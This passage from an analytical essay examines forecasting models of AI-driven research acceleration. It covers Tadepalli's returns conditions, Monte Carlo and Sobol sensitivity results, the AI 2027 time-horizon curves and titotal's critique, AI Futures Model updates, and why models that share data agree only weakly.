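|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up, from 4 to 16 | 3.5 to 0.9 | 14.7 to 3.7 |
| r, from 0.7 to 2.1 | 2.3 to 1.5 | 57 to 3.6 |
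| p, from 0.15 to 0.6 | 1.8 to 1.7 | 8.1 to 6.0 |
| Distance to the limit, from 6 to 16 years of progress | 1.8 to 1.8 | 9.3 to 6.9 |

Whether the initial speed-up or r matters more depends on how far ahead we want to predict. Over five doublings, the initial speed-up changes the time by a factor of 4, while r changes it by a factor of only 1.5. Over 24 doublings, the speed-up still changes the time by a factor of 4, but r changes it by a factor of about 16 because its effect compounds.

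Testing one input at a time can miss dangerous or reassuring combinations. Two inputs may each have little effect on the prediction when only one is set to the end of its range, but change it when both are.

### From task lengths to capability growth

Tadepalli varies all his inputs together. In his model, acceleration lasts only if AI becomes efficient quickly enough and also takes over research tasks quickly enough. To compare these conditions with data, he turns each into a ratio that must exceed 1:

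efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = k s g_h / ((1−σ) g_R)

Here g_ν, g_R and g_h are the growth rates of efficiency, research effort and the length of tasks AI can complete. Each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 2.5-fold yearly growth is a rate of 0.92. The efficiency returns are r, measured for the efficiency of running AI.

The capability returns are harder to estimate because there is no public list of AI research tasks and who does them. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it published only the totals. Tadepalli instead starts from METR's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, so the share of research left to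 people is the share of working hours spent on longer tasks.

How quickly that share shrinks depends on how many long tasks there are. Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail, meaning that above some length the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). Every doubling of the horizon then removes the same fraction of the remaining human work, which is 60% at his central value of k = 1.31. For example, if half of all research hours go into tasks longer than four hours, 20% go into tasks longer than eight hours and 8% into tasks longer than 16 (own arithmetic).

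METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, but some of that growth came from larger training runs. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without larger runs, so Tadepalli counts only the share of growth due to better software, s, which he puts at 46%. With software improvements alone, the horizon would double every 285 days, and the share of research left to people would fall by 69% a year (own arithmetic). A low σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, makes the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck, which lowers the capability returns.

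The estimate of k comes from 96 METR tasks that skilled people completed under timed conditions. Only 15 took longer than four hours, where Tadepalli starts the tail, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Starting the tail at one hour instead lowers k to 0.52. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Much of AI research lacks these, so a horizon measured on METR's tasks may overstate AI's ability to do messier work.

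### Drawing all the inputs at random

The next table gives Tadepalli's central value and range for each input. The returns columns show how returns change when only that input moves from the first endpoint of its range to the second (own calculations). With every input at its central value, efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45.

| Input | Central value | Range | Efficiency returns | Capability returns | Share of uncertainty |
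|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in efficiency | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 2.3 | no change | 45% |
| Yearly growth in research effort | 2.4-fold | 1.9 to 3.2 | 1.4 to 0.8 | 4.6 to 2.6 | 11% |
| Tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | no change | 1.4 to 4.9 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | no change | 1.3 to 7.9 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 46% | 31% to 71% | no change | 2.3 to 5.3 | 1% |
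| Doubling time of the horizon | 131 days | 161 to 107 | no change | 2.8 to 4.2 | 0% |

Varying any single input across its range never brings the capability returns below 1. But when Tadepalli ran a Monte Carlo simulation that drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times, the capability returns fell below 1 in 15% of the draws. This happens when several inputs are unfavourable together. For instance, if k is 0.52 and σ is 0, the capability returns are about 0.5 (own arithmetic).

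The simulation gives a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns. The median for the capability returns is 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45, because the ranges for k and σ extend further in the direction that lowers the returns.

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, so those draws produce a software intelligence explosion. In another 37%, AI takes over tasks fast enough but doesn't become efficient fast enough. The reverse happens in 7%, and neither condition holds in the remaining 7%. The 49% is the share of draws from ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since the efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

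The last column of the table shows how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. Each draw ends in either an explosion or no explosion, and the variance of that outcome is largest when the two are equally common. Tadepalli calculates the share of this variance that would disappear, on average, if researchers learned one input exactly and remained uncertain about the rest. This share is called a first-order Sobol index. Learning the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the variance, and learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs (own arithmetic).

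Explosions occur in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth. In the fastest fifth, efficiency grows at least about 3.6-fold a year and research effort never grows more than 3.2-fold, so the efficiency condition always holds. The other 15% of these draws don't explode because they fail the capability condition. In the slowest fifth, efficiency grows less than about 1.9-fold a year, which is roughly the slowest rate at which effort can grow, so the efficiency condition almost always fails (own arithmetic).

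### What the draws leave out

Even this range for efficiency growth may be too narrow. Tadepalli pools four estimates and gives half the weight to one by Gundlach and co-authors of 3.2-fold a year. It is based on the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, and excludes the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli splits the other half equally among estimates for pre-training (2.7-fold), computer vision (2.5-fold) and language model improvements that help equally at every scale (1.1-fold).

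His range of 1.5 to 7.5 reflects the uncertainty within each source's estimate but not the differences between sources, so it excludes one of the four estimates it is based on. It also excludes Epoch AI's tenfold figure for the whole stack, though that figure measures training efficiency rather than the cost of running AI. Explosions would occur in 85% of draws at tenfold growth, where the efficiency condition would always hold, and in none at 1.1-fold growth (own arithmetic).

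The result also depends on how Tadepalli weights the estimates. If Tadepalli left out the 1.1-fold estimate and kept the others in proportion, the central efficiency returns would rise from 1.07 to about 1.26 (own arithmetic). That estimate arguably deserves more weight, because an explosion on fixed hardware would have to happen without larger training runs. The growth rates also cover different periods, since Tadepalli measures research staff mostly since late 2022 but the cost of running AI from April 2024 to November 2025.

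A Sobol index can rank only the inputs that a model includes. Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, so his measure of uncertainty doesn't reflect the dispute over whether automated researchers would run short of it. In a model that included experiment compute, that dispute could easily be among the largest sources of uncertainty.

Tadepalli suggests that a government trying to prevent an explosion should focus on efficiency, because in his model slowing efficiency growth is enough on its own. Efficiency returns would have to fall by only about 6% to reach the threshold at his central estimate, but by 60% at the top of his interval (own arithmetic), so the ranking of the two conditions is more useful than the estimated size of the cut.

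### How much depends on the shape of the curve?

Drawing parameter values at random changes the numbers in an equation but not its form. The forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027* shows how much the form can matter. Its main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, estimated when AI would do the coding in AI research far faster and more cheaply than people. One of their methods extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80% reliability until it reached the length they thought such a system would need.

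They gave a probability of about 40% to a horizon that doubles at a constant rate, and about the same to one that grows faster than exponentially. In the faster version, the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If T₀ is the first doubling time and α the reduction, n doublings take

(T₀/α) × (1 − (1−α)^n)

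The term in brackets never exceeds 1, so even infinitely many doublings take at most T₀/α, or 45 months. Jones's law produces the same pattern when r is above 1. However, Lifland and Jurkovic did not derive the curve from AI speeding up research but added that effect separately, so even their "exponential" version accelerated.

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025) that the 45-month limit depends on neither the starting horizon nor the required one. Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough, while Lifland required one of ten years. The table shows how many months each version takes before any speed-up from AI research, assuming a 2,000-hour working year (own arithmetic).

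| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

Starting from a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than METR measured, delays the ten-year horizon by only eight months on the faster curve. When a Reddit user ran the actual forecast with this change, the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the change caused longer delays on the curves with constant doubling times.

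The date is much more sensitive to α. Reaching a ten-year horizon takes 51 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last and 28 months if it is 15% shorter (own arithmetic). The original forecast fixed α at 10% in every simulation, so its random draws could not show this sensitivity. Lifland has since let α vary.

METR's 11 data points are not enough to choose a curve. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each, and both followed the data closely. By 2030, one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible argument for ignoring some of the data, but endorsed none of them. The earliest reaches Lifland's ten-year horizon in the middle of 2026, and at least one never does.

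In another test, titotal ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. Running a model backwards usefully supplements the usual sensitivity tests because it can rule out combinations of parameter values that look reasonable individually.

### The reply and the later models

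Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that forecasters sometimes have to include effects that nobody can measure yet. They argued that faster-than-exponential growth is plausible at long horizons because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. titotal answered that, on the original curve, AI would go from 1,000-year to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, which is too little time for compute, data or staff to change much.

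The argument about skills supports a curve that bends upwards, but not this particular one, because growth can outpace every exponential and still remain finite at every date, as Ord's examples show. But a constant doubling time is also an assumption about the future, and titotal did not show that it is correct.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing the errors and weaknesses found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's parameters. The median moved more than two years later without any new evidence about AI. The team still considered the early dates a serious possibility.

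The later AI Futures Model uses METR's horizons to set how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding, so the choice of horizon still matters, though the model has many other parameters. In August 2026, AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become slightly earlier and that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident.

Members of the AI Futures Project get different dates from the same model. The project attributes much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland about when coding will be automated to different intuitions about how quickly coding agents will improve. Their largest difference about what happens afterwards is how steeply each expects AI's research taste to rise. A sensitivity analysis of the model does not capture adjustments made from outside it, such as those based on intuition.

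### When the milestone moves

A forecast can also change because the forecaster changes what counts as reaching the milestone. The AI Futures Model predicts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the task horizon he required for this milestone from three years to one, among other changes. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount.

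Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, so at METR's rate since 2023 of one doubling every 131 days, the lower requirement would bring the date forward by about seven months (own arithmetic). The total shift is roughly a year and a half, and the other changes would have to explain the rest. If doubling times are getting shorter, the lower requirement explains even less. Someone who saw only the two medians might take the whole shift as evidence that AI was progressing faster than expected.

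The same problem affects comparisons between forecasts. For example, published estimates of how long the useful period lasts use different start and end milestones, so they can differ by years even if the forecasters agree about everything else.

### Parameters and predictions compared

The table lists the parameters from all the models. "Direct" means that the length of time changes in proportion to the parameter or its inverse. The example in the last row assumes a threefold initial speed-up and an r of 1.2.

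| Parameter | Does progress accelerate? | How fast is it? | How long is the useful period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | Yes if above 1 under full automation | Small effect at first, very large after dozens of doublings | Small effect if the gap between the two levels is narrow, large if it is wide |
| Initial speed-up | No effect | Direct effect | Direct effect: twice the speed-up, half the time |
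| Substitution between labour and experiments, σ | Below 1, a fixed number of experiments eventually stops acceleration | A low value limits the gain from AI labour | Longer if σ is low |
| Rate at which AI takes over research tasks | Must be high enough, as well as r | Limits speed while people still do essential work | Longer if many tasks remain when AI becomes very useful |
| Growth in compute | Can tip a fading loop into acceleration if AI helps to expand the supply | Raises speed even if r is below 1 | Shorter if compute grows |
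| Minimum generation time | Ends acceleration when rounds cannot get shorter, if gains per round stay constant | Limits the top speed | At least as long as the rounds needed to cross the gap |
| Distance to the limits of software | Determines when acceleration ends | Small effect on the first few years of progress | Small effect unless the takeover level is near the limits |
| Gap between the usefulness and takeover levels | No effect | No effect | Large effect: about 4 months for two doublings, 15 for ten |

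The best-studied parameter, r, has the most influence on the first column of predictions. The initial speed-up and the gap between the two levels do not affect that column, but they largely determine how long a short useful period lasts. Researchers have estimated r from decades of software data, whereas estimates of the other two rest mostly on judgement. Better estimates of r alone would therefore do little to narrow the forecasts that matter most for planning safety work.

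Some parameters in the table also affect one another. If experiments are a tight bottleneck, both σ and the initial speed-up are low. A modeler who draws the two independently will include impossible combinations, such as a 30-fold speed-up alongside a severe shortage of experiments. Tadepalli draws his six inputs independently because they come from separate estimates, but separate estimates can share an error. For example, an error in training compute would affect both his figure for pre-training efficiency and his split of horizon growth between software and compute.

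### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Tadepalli compares his efficiency returns with published estimates of the returns to software research. The published estimates that give a single central value range from 0.83 to 1.89. Many of them reuse the same data, so they are not all independent evidence for a value near 1.

| Data | Models that use them |
|---|---|
| Estimates of efficiency in computer vision | Forethought, Davidson and Houlden, Tadepalli |
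| Ho and co-authors' estimate of pre-training efficiency | Forethought, Cunningham and colleagues, Tadepalli |
| Epoch AI's counts of staff at AI companies | Cunningham and colleagues, Tadepalli |
| METR's time horizons | Tadepalli, the AI 2027 forecast, the AI Futures Model |

The final figures from Forethought and from Davidson and Houlden start from the same number, but different adjustments can make them look independent. Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 adds some new information because half its weight comes from the cost of running AI, but the other half comes from sources that earlier models had already used.

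The equations also have common origins. Forethought, Davidson and Houlden, and Tadepalli all build on Jones's law, so they would all be wrong if it failed under full automation. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), its researcher's model of near-full research automation is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Similar dates from these two models would show that the simplification preserved the result, but would add little evidence that the dates are right.

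A single error can therefore move several forecasts in the same direction. If pre-training efficiency really grew at half the rate that Ho and co-authors estimated, Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of r would fall from 1 to 0.5, and they would require each extra point on Epoch's capability index to raise research effort by about 31% instead of 15%. Tadepalli's central efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.97, just below the threshold (own arithmetic).
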